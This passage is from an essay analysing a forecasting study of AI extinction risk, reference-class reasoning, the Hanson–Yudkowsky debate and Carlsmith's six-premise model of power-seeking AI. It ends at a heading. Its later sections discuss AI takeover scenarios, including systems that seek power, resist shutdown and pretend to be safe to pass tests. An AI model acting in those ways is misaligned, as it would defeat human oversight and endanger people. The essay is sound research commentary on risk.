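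The groups also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. Such a disaster could leave three billion people alive, whereas the study's definition of existential catastrophe is so strict that a few million survivors who eventually rebuilt would be enough to avoid one. The ratio between the groups' estimates is about 170 for existential catastrophe and 32 for the looser question. Disagreement about survival and recovery therefore seems to explain a factor of about five, more than it appeared to explain in the tournament, but the remaining factor of 32 is still very large.

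### Why people changed their numbers

The larger of the study's two headline changes, the fall in the concerned group's median from 25% to 20%, came from one participant's reaction to the news. The median of eleven estimates is the sixth-highest, and the same person was sixth before and after the eight weeks. This person lowered their estimate because the response to AI risk in recent months had been more serious than they expected. If they had stayed at 25%, the median would have too, even though five others lowered their estimates.

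That spring, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. Two of the concerned participants cited this kind of change when they lowered their estimates. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk. The other went from 21% to 18% after giving more thought to regulation.

Of the other three who lowered their estimates, one gave no reason. Another went from 65% to 55% and credited the forum and the project's quick forecasting exercises. This person now gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over but doesn't soon kill everyone, which changed their view of what happens after people lose control but left the chance of losing control much the same. The last went from 22.9% to 17.5% because of a base rate, although their group supposedly distrusts base rates. They had learned that the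 record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species extinct was less bleak than they had thought.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. The skeptic whose final estimate was the group's median had gone from 0.1% to 0.12%, having become less certain about how AI would develop and more inclined to think that people would find it too useful to keep out of dangerous settings. Another went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period in which AI systems are gaining control over humans but aren't yet clearly superior. A third raised their estimate partly because they reread the question and realized they had given too little thought to the fact that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. They also cited the number of unknowns and the worries of AI developers such as Geoffrey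 Hinton.

Discussing instrumental convergence, a central argument of the concerned experts, led one skeptic to raise an initial estimate of 3%. The argument is that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down. The skeptic later came down to 2%, expecting regulation to restrict open-source work and slow the technology. News about regulation therefore lowered estimates on both sides, which is one reason it did little to close the gap.

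Opponents who work together often keep most of their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated." They rarely abandoned their original theory. Some of these scholars had new results to react to because they had run studies with their opponents, whereas the forecasters mostly had one another's arguments about events decades away. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly note that discussion and online comments gave participants little new evidence about what AI will do.

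### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organizers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. If the groups had been misunderstanding each other, each group's version of the other's case should have looked odd to the other, but the versions mostly matched. Skeptics and concerned participants both gave these arguments for skepticism: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, theory without real examples deserves little weight, and people would probably manage to control AI.

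Two participants in the concerned group explained the skeptics' distrust of theory as well as any skeptic did. Pascal wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is "not a good basis for a probabilistic forecast." Stella observed that many arguments for AI risk go through several steps without direct evidence and depend on vague concepts such as intelligence. She then took an outside view of them: "As a reference class, these types of arguments are often wrong."

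Blake, a skeptic, represented the opposing side equally well. Asked for the concerned side's best arguments, Blake wrote that skeptics were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines." Blake was imitating an opponent, and evidently knew where the opponent thought skeptics went wrong. Quoted alone, the remark could be mistaken for a skeptic giving up on base rates.

The summaries did have gaps. The concerned group's list began with the argument that human survival requires many things to go right, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version omits this argument. The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned to list a precautionary argument, that extremely dangerous possibilities call for great caution even when they are unlikely. That argument is a good reason to spend money on a small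 risk, but not a reason to think the risk is large, as the concerned group did. Some skeptics may have understood the separate arguments without seeing how anyone got from them to 20%. But people could list only three arguments, so they had to leave some out.

A few participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or had the facts wrong. Three of the eleven concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics, while only one skeptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues variously describe their evidence against misunderstanding and poor engagement as "moderate" and "strong". "Moderate" seems right, since people can summarize an argument accurately without appreciating why others find it convincing. Still, the median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the skeptics' median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points, so it seems unlikely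 that a little more reading would have persuaded them.

### Theory and precedent

Rosenberg and colleagues considered three explanations besides misunderstanding. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained little of the gap. Long-term expectations mattered more, since the groups came much closer to agreeing when they considered a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The third explanation was that the two groups trusted different kinds of evidence and argument, on AI and perhaps on other subjects.

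The skeptics tended to think the world is too complicated to follow anyone's theory. "Whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," Blake told Wesley, a concerned participant. Blake made an exception for theories solidly grounded in something like mathematics. Gus had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to be very wary of them, and objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence." Blake also mentioned past alarms that had come to little, including the Y2K computer bug.

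The skeptics also expected change to be slow. Ash thought people usually underestimate how long it takes to adopt something completely new, and Blake pointed to old technologies that had stayed in use after people predicted they would disappear. But the median skeptic still gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, compared with 88% for the median concerned expert.

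The groups disagreed about what would follow. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that such AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost, a collective decision or something else, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. They differed even more over whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any one year by 2070. The median skeptic gave this a 2% chance and the median concerned participant 43%, and the highest forecast among the skeptics was below the lowest in the concerned group.

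Concerned participants thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to be a good guide. Wesley told Blake that sticking close to reference classes was "less appropriate in this domain," and so preferred to argue from the details of AI. Pascal wrote that base rates are "not very helpful" if AGI is transformative enough to bring growth of 15% a year. Most skeptics thought such growth very unlikely, so they could agree with Pascal's claim and still use base rates.

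Wesley's other objection is harder to answer. In the closing survey, Wesley wrote that "different reference classes point to different priors," or starting estimates, and that this should at least cast doubt on extremely confident ones. This holds even if AI turns out to be fairly ordinary. A forecaster who takes several reference classes seriously can't average them and get one in a million if one of them gives a high figure. The objection is much weaker against a skeptic whose estimate is 1%.

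Wesley also denied that the case for AI risk is especially long or convoluted. In Wesley's summary, people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want. A skeptic would say that each part of this summary depends on several unstated steps. The two sides therefore disagreed about both whether the argument was a long chain and how far to trust long chains.

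Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned experts thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than they are.

### Two arguments from the forum

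One exchange on the forum was friendly and detailed but settled nothing. Blake asked why an AI that wanted to be rid of humans would hurry, since it might live forever. A moderator, who admitted to speculating, suggested that the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year and that humans might build a rival AI. Blake doubted that a superintelligent AI would spend its time grabbing resources when it could explore the mysteries of the universe or create beauty.

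The moderator answered that those purposes require energy too, and that an AI with harmless aims could still kill everyone as a side effect. Blake thought an AI might need very little, such as a quiet place with a few solar panels to do mathematics for eternity. Blake agreed that an AI could kill everyone by accident, but thought it could also develop a doglike need to please people. Blake thought the concerned side found catastrophes much easier to imagine than the many harmless futures.

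Neither the moderator nor Blake disputed that the dangerous outcome was possible. The moderator tried to show that many different AI systems would have reasons to do the same dangerous thing, which a theoretical argument must establish to show that catastrophe is likely. Blake treated the result as one of a nearly infinite number of stories. Blake also thought such questions were hard to debate productively, and quoted a researcher's remark that we can't yet use observation or mathematics to check theories of AI risk.

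One thread debated whether AGI would rapidly speed up its own development. Kim, a skeptic, argued from precedent that books, trucks and computer chips all made it easier to produce more of the same, but none of them set off explosive growth. Xander, from the concerned group, thought AGI was different because it could do research. In Xander's view, the main limit on growth has been how fast people can invent things, and data centers could add artificial researchers much faster than humans can raise a new generation.

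Kim answered that Google could already afford to hire many more AI researchers and chose not to, presumably because the returns were too low. This is an inside-view argument about how companies weigh costs, so skeptics were willing to reason about causes too. Kim relied on causes that anyone can observe today, while Xander's argument depended on machines that didn't yet exist. That may describe the difference between the groups better than a split between base rates and theory.

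### Is it really a difference in worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues offer their account of the two worldviews as a set of observations and say that a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. They drew it from forum posts, calls and survey answers but don't count how often each group used each kind of argument, so readers mostly have to trust that the quotations are typical. Some of the account has direct support. For example, three skeptics in the closing survey named the long chain of events needed for extinction as their main disagreement with the other side.

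A commenter on the institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned participants trust multi-step theoretical arguments in general or only when the subject is AI. If it's only AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. We can't tell from the study, because all its debates were about AI. The institute has said it would like to find out whether the difference persists in other debates.

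Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions the two sides had to defend. AGI has never existed, and no technology has ever killed everyone, so a person who expects humanity to survive can point to the record. Someone who expects a catastrophe is predicting a break with the record and needs a theory of what would cause it. On this view, two people who reason the same way would start to sound like a skeptic and a concerned expert as soon as they disagreed about AI. This probably explains much of what the participants wrote, but not Gus's distrust of thought experiments, which Gus said went back to college.

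Another commenter accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side. The commenter wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is unlikely to be an exception. The commenter would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had all raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%.

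This has some merit, but how much depends on why the skeptics didn't change their minds. If they judged the case for AI risk on its merits and found it weak, their verdict is real evidence against it. If they heavily discounted all multi-step theories about the future, they would have kept their view whether this theory was good or bad. What Blake and Gus wrote suggests that they did some of both.

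### Twenty-two people, chosen because they disagreed

This study can't be used to calculate a correlation between relying on base rates and giving low estimates, because it didn't measure how much anyone relied on base rates. The organizers also deliberately recruited from the two ends of the range of estimates. They left out most of the people in the middle, who might have combined base rates with inside-view arguments or shown that the way people reason has little to do with their estimates.

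Recruitment may have exaggerated the contrast in another way. The organizers looked for concerned participants who could present their side's views clearly, which could favor people especially fluent in theory. The groups also differed in ways not obviously related to base rates. Skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and communicated more by email. Some early reviewers suspected that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. With only two groups, any of these traits would appear to correlate with high or low estimates.

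Members of the same group also reasoned differently. Six concerned participants thought a year of 15% growth would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make one more likely. Vincent gave a 60% chance of catastrophe if such growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because the growth would show that very powerful AI existed. Stella gave 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so she reasoned that growth on this scale would mean people had learned to control powerful systems. This disagreement gives some support to the skeptics' distrust of theory, since two people willing to reason from theory drew opposite conclusions from the same event.

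Stella gave the growth a 52% chance, so these answers imply an overall estimate of about 10%. Pascal's was 9%. Both concerned participants who expressed the skeptics' doubts about theory so well therefore had estimates far below their group's starting median of 25%. Perhaps people who find those doubts persuasive lower their estimates even if they remain worried. Two people are far too few to establish that, and both expressed the doubts while summarizing their opponents' views.

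## Which past events should AI be compared with?

A forecaster who starts from a base rate must first choose a set of past cases, and for AI that choice can change the starting estimate more than a thousandfold. Wesley objected in the 2023 study that different reference classes give different starting estimates, a long-standing difficulty that philosophers call the reference class problem.

An event belongs to many classes, and each class has its own rate. Suppose an insurer is estimating the chance that a woman will live to 80. She is a nonsmoker, a mountaineer and the daughter of two people who died at 60, and the insurer would find a different rate for each of those groups. Counting only people who share all three traits would give a group more like her, but each added trait leaves fewer people to count. With enough traits, the group contains only the woman herself, and it provides no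 rate because nobody knows yet how long she will live.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, including those that define it as a person's degree of belief rather than a frequency. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, discusses the same difficulty in medicine and thinks the real question is which objective considerations should constrain that belief. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have nothing like the thousands of earlier patients among whom a doctor can choose a comparison group.

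Participants in the 2023 study brought up the Industrial Revolution, economic growth from new technologies in other periods, earlier scares about technology, and the rate at which species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues give no base rate for any of these reference classes.

### Turning a record into a probability

A record with no disasters in it doesn't show that the chance of disaster is zero. If a new machine has run for three days without a fault, nobody should conclude that it will never break. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for such cases, the rule of succession:

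chance that it happens next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the event happened. The forecaster adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, and then calculates the share of all cases in which it happened. The machine's chance of a fault on its fourth day is therefore 1/5, or 20%. After 98 good days, the chance is down to 1%.

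The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. It also assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considered every possible rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. That starting point hardly matters once there are thousands of cases. With twenty cases it matters a lot, and with none the rule gives 50%, which comes entirely from the assumption. (Some people think AI has no usable reference class and therefore no meaningful probability at all.)

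### Three thousand centuries without extinction

Humanity's survival is the longest record available. *Homo sapiens* is about 315,000 years old, judging by a fossil from Morocco, so our species has survived some 3,000 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of 1/3,002, or about 0.03%, that we go extinct in the next century.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked instead how high the risk could have been. If the risk of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t at a cautious 200,000 years and looked for values of μ that would make surviving that long very unlikely. Humanity's chance of lasting this long would have been about one in a million with an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten with an annual risk of 1 in 87,000. They conclude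 that the true annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, which is about 0.1% a century. These are upper bounds, so they are compatible with the 0.03% a century from Laplace's rule.

The ceilings apply to natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues deliberately leave out human-made dangers, and they write that nobody can give a similar guarantee for risks our ancestors didn't face. AI is such a risk. Almost all of the 3,000 centuries passed without electricity, so they provide very little information about what advanced computers might do.

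This class seems to work well for natural dangers. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rule gives 1/20,002, or 0.005% a century. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave almost the same figure, 0.0043%, for extinction from natural causes by 2100, though they may have reached it using a different method.

Another problem with records of survival is that only survivors can read them. Suppose it always takes a species about 200,000 years to develop science. Then anyone who can date fossils will find 200,000 years of survival behind them, even if the risk was high all along and their ancestors were just lucky.

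Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. In one model, the ability to do science arrives by chance at a steady rate, and the ceilings rise by less than a factor of two even if science is extremely slow to arrive. In a very dangerous world, most species would die out early, and the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, so their records of survival would be short, unlike ours. Our record becomes uninformative only if science takes a very long and nearly fixed time to arrive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible because chance plays some part in nearly every biological and cultural process.

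### Technology scares

Past alarms about technology, such as the Y2K fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, are a closer match to AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster lists 20 alarms about new technologies, all of them false. The rule gives 1/22, or about 4.5%, for the chance that the next alarm is true. Skeptics use this argument, but its result is higher than the 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 that the median AI expert in the tournament gave. A short list of false alarms can't by itself support a probability as low as 0.12%, the skeptics' final median for existential catastrophe. That would take more than 800 false alarms.

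The rule starts by giving a new technology a 50% chance of ending the world, which a skeptic could fairly call absurd. With so few cases, a different starting point changes the result. Some risk analysts use 1/(3n) for records without failures, which gives 1.7% for the 20 alarms. But a forecaster who starts at one in a thousand must have some reason other than those alarms.

It also isn't obvious which alarms were false. Programmers spent years repairing software before 2000, so the quiet New Year might mean that people had exaggerated the danger or that the repairs had worked. Other warnings were correct, such as those about asbestos, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. If five of 25 alarms were true, the rule gives 6/27, or 22%.

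None of those came close to ending humanity, so the skeptic may want to count only warnings of extinction. But anyone alive to compile that list will find that no warning on it has yet come true, even if the dangers were real and humanity was lucky. A long list is still some evidence of safety, because if such technologies often killed everyone, most people who ever made a list would have made a short one. But it is weaker evidence than the same number of failed warnings about disasters that the person counting would have survived.

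Skeptics can also compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which spread through most of the economy. None of them killed a tenth of humanity within five years. If a forecaster counts 24 such technologies, the rule gives 1/26, or just under 4%, for the next one. Again, the list is too short to support a much lower figure.

This class is more informative about speed than about danger. New technologies have usually taken a long time to spread, and even Wesley, on the concerned side, acknowledged that many reference classes "point hard against transformative growth." Lessons about danger are harder to draw because earlier technologies, such as the steam engine, had no goals and could not make plans. The record is reassuring if AI systems remain tools, but it's unclear why the safety of steam engines should be relevant to AI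 systems that come to act on their own.

### Species that met humans

The concerned group also had a base rate, taken from the species that died out after humans arrived. If a forecaster counts ten large species that met humans and finds that seven died out, the rule gives an 8/12, or 67%, chance that the next one will die out. These counts are also invented, and the result depends heavily on which species the forecaster includes.

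A forecaster who includes every kind of animal and plant gets a much lower number. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) note in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that people commonly put recent extinction rates at 100 to 1,000 times the rate before humans, which earlier researchers took to be one extinction per million species per year. Multiplying the two gives a typical species a roughly 1% to 10% chance of dying out in a century. De Vos and colleagues think the rate before humans was substantially lower, which would make the increase since then larger but wouldn't change the recent rate.

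So the class gives 67% if humans would be to AI what mammoths were to humans, and a few percent if they would be what beetles are. Counting famous victims such as mammoths exaggerates the danger, because people remember the animals that vanished more readily than the many that survived the arrival of humans. The losses were also spread over tens of thousands of years, while the forecasts run only to 2100.

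The base rate affected at least one forecast. The concerned participant who found this record less bleak than expected cut an estimate by about a quarter, which suggests that the participant treated the comparison as evidence and not only as a figure of speech. The new estimate was still far above any skeptic's, so the participant evidently had other reasons for worry.

Blake objected to the comparison itself. People kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but Blake doubted that any society had ever tried to kill every cockroach on Earth, most of which live nowhere near humans. This is a good objection to the idea that a superior species will set out to exterminate an inferior one, but it doesn't address species that humans wiped out unintentionally by clearing their habitat. That possibility worries people like Teshi, from the concerned group, who compared a future run by AI to the present,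 in which humans shape most of the planet's surface more than other mammals do.

Unlike mammoths, humans design their potential competitors, and they can test AI systems, train them and refuse to deploy them. How reassuring this is depends on how well those measures work, and the fossil record provides no evidence about that.

The two groups also disagreed about when the comparison would begin to apply. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would be the main force determining the future, as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median skeptic 2450. A skeptic could therefore fully accept the comparison with extinct species and still give a low estimate of the risk by 2100.

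Here are the figures from all these classes. Apart from the two survival records, the counts are only illustrations.

| Reference class | Past cases | Times it happened | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% for extinction in the next century |
| Centuries of the genus *Homo* | 20,000 | 0 | 0.005% for extinction in the next century |
| Technology alarms, all false | 20 | 0 | 4.5% that the next alarm is true |
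| Technology alarms, some true | 25 | 5 | 22% that the next alarm is true |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 0 | 3.8% that the next one kills over 10% of humanity within five years |
| Large species that met humans | 10 | 7 | 67% that the next such species dies out |

The rows measure different outcomes, and only the survival records are tied to a period of time. To turn any of the others into a forecast for 2100, someone has to judge how likely AI is to be a case of that kind before then.

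### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups in the 2023 study agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was human extinction, while the concerned group thought it was human survival alongside smarter AI. A claim is extraordinary if its initial probability is very low, and that probability depends on the reference class.

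Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is needed. It multiplies the odds of a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it's false. To reach an estimate of 20%, someone who starts from humanity's survival record, at 0.03%, needs evidence about 750 times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't. Someone who starts from the 20 false alarms, at 4.5%, needs evidence only about five times likelier. To come down to 20%, someone who starts at 67% because of the extinct species needs evidence eight times likelier in a world where humans survive. All three could apply the same slogan consistently and still require very different evidence.

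In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview with Hanania, the economist Robin Hanson described how such disputes tend to go. A small group adopts a view that looks unlikely on broad grounds and discusses it in great detail, while outsiders mostly talk about the idea itself. Hanson's example was people who think the official account of 9/11 is false and want to discuss a particular building or piece of testimony.

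The description fits the debate about AI risk fairly well, since skeptics talk about how implausible doom is in general, while people who are concerned talk about the details of AI systems. But it would also fit a small group that was right. Outsiders have limited time and reasonably ignore most such groups, so their lack of interest in the details is weak evidence about whether those details are sound.

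### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson has argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about reference classes for AI since at least October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to a futurist mailing list, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of checking how long similar innovations took.

Yudkowsky (2005) answered in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He wrote that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent draws from a single source. He considered anything looser an analogy, and said people tend to pick analogies after deciding what they want to conclude. He also thought that anyone who tried to put a number on AI's arrival date was in trouble.

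Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require such strict conditions, and suggested a class made up of past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events. A researcher could count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't instead be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He objected that Hanson must have had a fair idea of what the collection would contain when he proposed it, and that whoever compiled it would have to decide what counted, because nobody had a ready-made list.

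Yudkowsky pointed out that Kahneman's textbook team had an obvious reference class because other teams had tried to do pretty much the same thing. That is true, but requiring that much similarity is too strict. The handful of curriculum projects Seymour Fox recalled surely differed in many ways, but the comparison was still useful. Yudkowsky's point about when people choose the class is stronger, because a class chosen after someone has formed an opinion about AI can't provide independent support for that opinion.

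By 2008, Hanson had a more developed proposal based on the long history of growth. Animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860. The industrial economy started with a doubling time of 58 years and now doubles in about 15. Hanson concluded that growth continues at a steady rate for long periods and then, with little warning, becomes much faster.

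According to Yudkowsky, Hanson forecast that the economy would double every one to two weeks after the next jump. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the size of the earlier jumps instead gives a doubling every three weeks to three months, and Hanson has since used a figure of one month. Even monthly doubling would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 study thought even a single year of 15% growth was very unlikely. Hanson and the skeptics both relied on the historical record, so a forecast based on history can still predict great change. But Hanson didn't expect a jump in growth to mean that AI would kill everyone.

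Yudkowsky (2008) objected to any reasoning from resemblances in *The Outside View's Domain*, using an argument from Plato as an example. Plato argued that sleep and waking are opposites and each comes from the other. Life and death are also opposites, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the underworld. But sleep and death have different causes, so the pattern in sleep gives no reason to expect the same pattern in death.

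He used Moore's law to show how the same problem could arise with technology. Computing power had doubled at a fairly regular pace for decades, but that pace depended partly on human engineers. If engineers could think a million times faster, the old pace would be a poor guide to the new one. One reader objected that computers already did much of the work of designing chips, and the pace had stayed about the same because each generation was harder to design than the last. So even this seemingly safe causal argument needs an estimate of how fast chip design gets harder.

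Hanson thought that two things could usefully be compared if they shared a well-understood feature, even if they differed greatly inside. Economists often make such comparisons. He also said that he only wanted outside views to get as much attention as inside views, and he put the chance that his growth pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) is the best-known statement of Yudkowsky's case. Experiments show that students who say they will finish an assignment ten days early typically finish one day early, as they did the last time. With hundreds of such cases, it makes sense to predict one day and ignore a student's explanation of why this time will be different. Yudkowsky compared this prediction to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar balls have come out. A handful of growth jumps over hundreds of millions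 of years provides much less evidence, and the success of outside views with homework doesn't show that they work for self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky called the dispute over which comparison to use "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed belief in a coming technological singularity with other beliefs in a new world, good or evil, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky compared it with the beginning of life and the beginning of human design, when anyone who expected things to go on as before would have been badly wrong. Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged to whichever class fits the outcome. Yudkowsky preferred to avoid such comparisons and use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions.

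In the comments, Hanson said it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people. He saw inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. He cared about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were, and he asked for the track record of people who had made predictions using concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter defended him, noting that someone can say they expect an argument to be weak without refusing to hear it.

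They then had the same kind of argument about aliens. Hanson thought the obvious guide to a future meeting with aliens was past meetings between civilizations. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate from those meetings, which had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. Both used much the same history, but Hanson took the average and Yudkowsky, to make a point, took the trend. The history doesn't determine which method is right.

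Each of them seems to have found a weakness in the other's argument. Reference classes work well for homework, but that doesn't show which class AI belongs to. Yudkowsky's alternative of making only weak, vague predictions might establish that self-improving AI would eventually change everything, but it can't by itself support a high estimate of catastrophe, such as 20% by 2100.

### What a defense of a class looks like

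Hanson applies the outside view to AI risk most directly in *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), which compares controlling AI with controlling machines and organizations. Machines mostly do narrow jobs, and when they fail, they mainly hurt the people who use them. Rulers, firms and government agencies have broader tasks and do drift out of control, but they too mostly harm the people involved with them. People learned to control organizations largely by watching real ones go wrong. Hanson therefore expected failures of AI control to cause local losses, such as bad dates for people who let an AI choose their partners, and more waste in large systems, but not to threaten humanity.

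Hanson explicitly assumed a mostly peaceful world in which no single AI project suddenly becomes more powerful than everyone else. He also assumed that advanced AI was centuries away, which is very hard to believe now. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he thought the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones, but AI has since gone far beyond anything those booms produced.

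Even if Hanson's assumptions about peace and gradual progress hold, the comparison with firms and governments may fail. Every organization in the historical record needed people to work for it, pay it or obey it, which gave them some power over it. In his scenario, software does nearly all the jobs and humans add little value. Counting past organizations would not reveal this difference. Hanson saw part of the problem, writing that people who don't speed up with a faster world face larger risks unless they find faster allies to protect them.

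In *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson says that he and people worried about AI disagree about whether it will follow the historical pattern, in which every venture and every innovation has been small compared with the world economy. He expects that it will, whereas they think one small venture might stumble on an innovation so powerful that its AI overtakes the rest of the world combined. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as a book, Hanson pointed out that at most three bursts of mutually improving tools in human history had substantially changed the world's growth rate. He asked what could justify assigning even a tiny chance to a particular company being about to start another.

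That is a fair use of a base rate, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a sudden takeover by a single project. But whether the record applies depends on how AI works, and in particular on whether an AI that improves itself is enough like a company that improves its tools. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' ceilings have a similar limit. They are convincing for asteroids because we know that asteroids strike no more often now than they did 100,000 years ago, but they are unconvincing for AI because the causes of an AI catastrophe are new. Both comparisons require causal knowledge to decide whether the new case is similar enough to the old ones.

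Once a forecaster has chosen which past events to compare AI with, the base rate constrains the estimate. Someone who accepts that AI is like past technologies can't then put the chance of catastrophe at 50% because a story about doom is vivid. The concerned participant who used extinct species as a guide had to lower an estimate when the record turned out to be milder than expected.

Forecasters who can't decide on one class can use several. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) recommends this, and suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Combining classes makes it hard to reach a very low estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives almost all the weight to humanity's survival record, at 0.03%, and the rest to the large species that met humans, at 67%. To reach the skeptics' 0.12%, the forecaster must give the species comparison only about a one-in-750 chance of being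 the right one for this century. With the milder rate of 1% to 10% for species in general, that chance could be about 1% to 9%. A skeptic can defend weights like these, but only by arguing about what AI systems are like and how soon they could overpower people.

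## How do arguments from mechanism reach high numbers, and how far does distrust lower them?

To get a probability from an argument from mechanism, someone has to divide it into steps and estimate how likely each step is. The best-known attempt to do this is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith starts from instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. He contrasts a power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it can't outwit the people trying to contain it.

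### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it models the world accurately enough to represent what it could gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his figures and those a group of superforecasters later gave for the same premises, with a running product for each set.

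| Premise (all by 2070) | 2021 report | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
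| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises and gets about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He uses Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which is broader than the one in the 2023 follow-up study. That study's forecasts also ran to a different date, 2100, so its figures aren't directly comparable with his.

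He found the premise about safety the hardest to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Tests should also catch many problems before release, unless the system is pretending to be safe. However, some developers will be careless, and competition will push others to follow them.

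He put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at 65% because he expected smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them, though perhaps not well enough. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but that is far short of everyone being disempowered, so he thought humanity would more likely than not recover even from damage on that scale.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by 15% (from 40% to 46%, for instance) would double the product to about 10%. Carlsmith's results ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

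### Where the superforecasters disagreed

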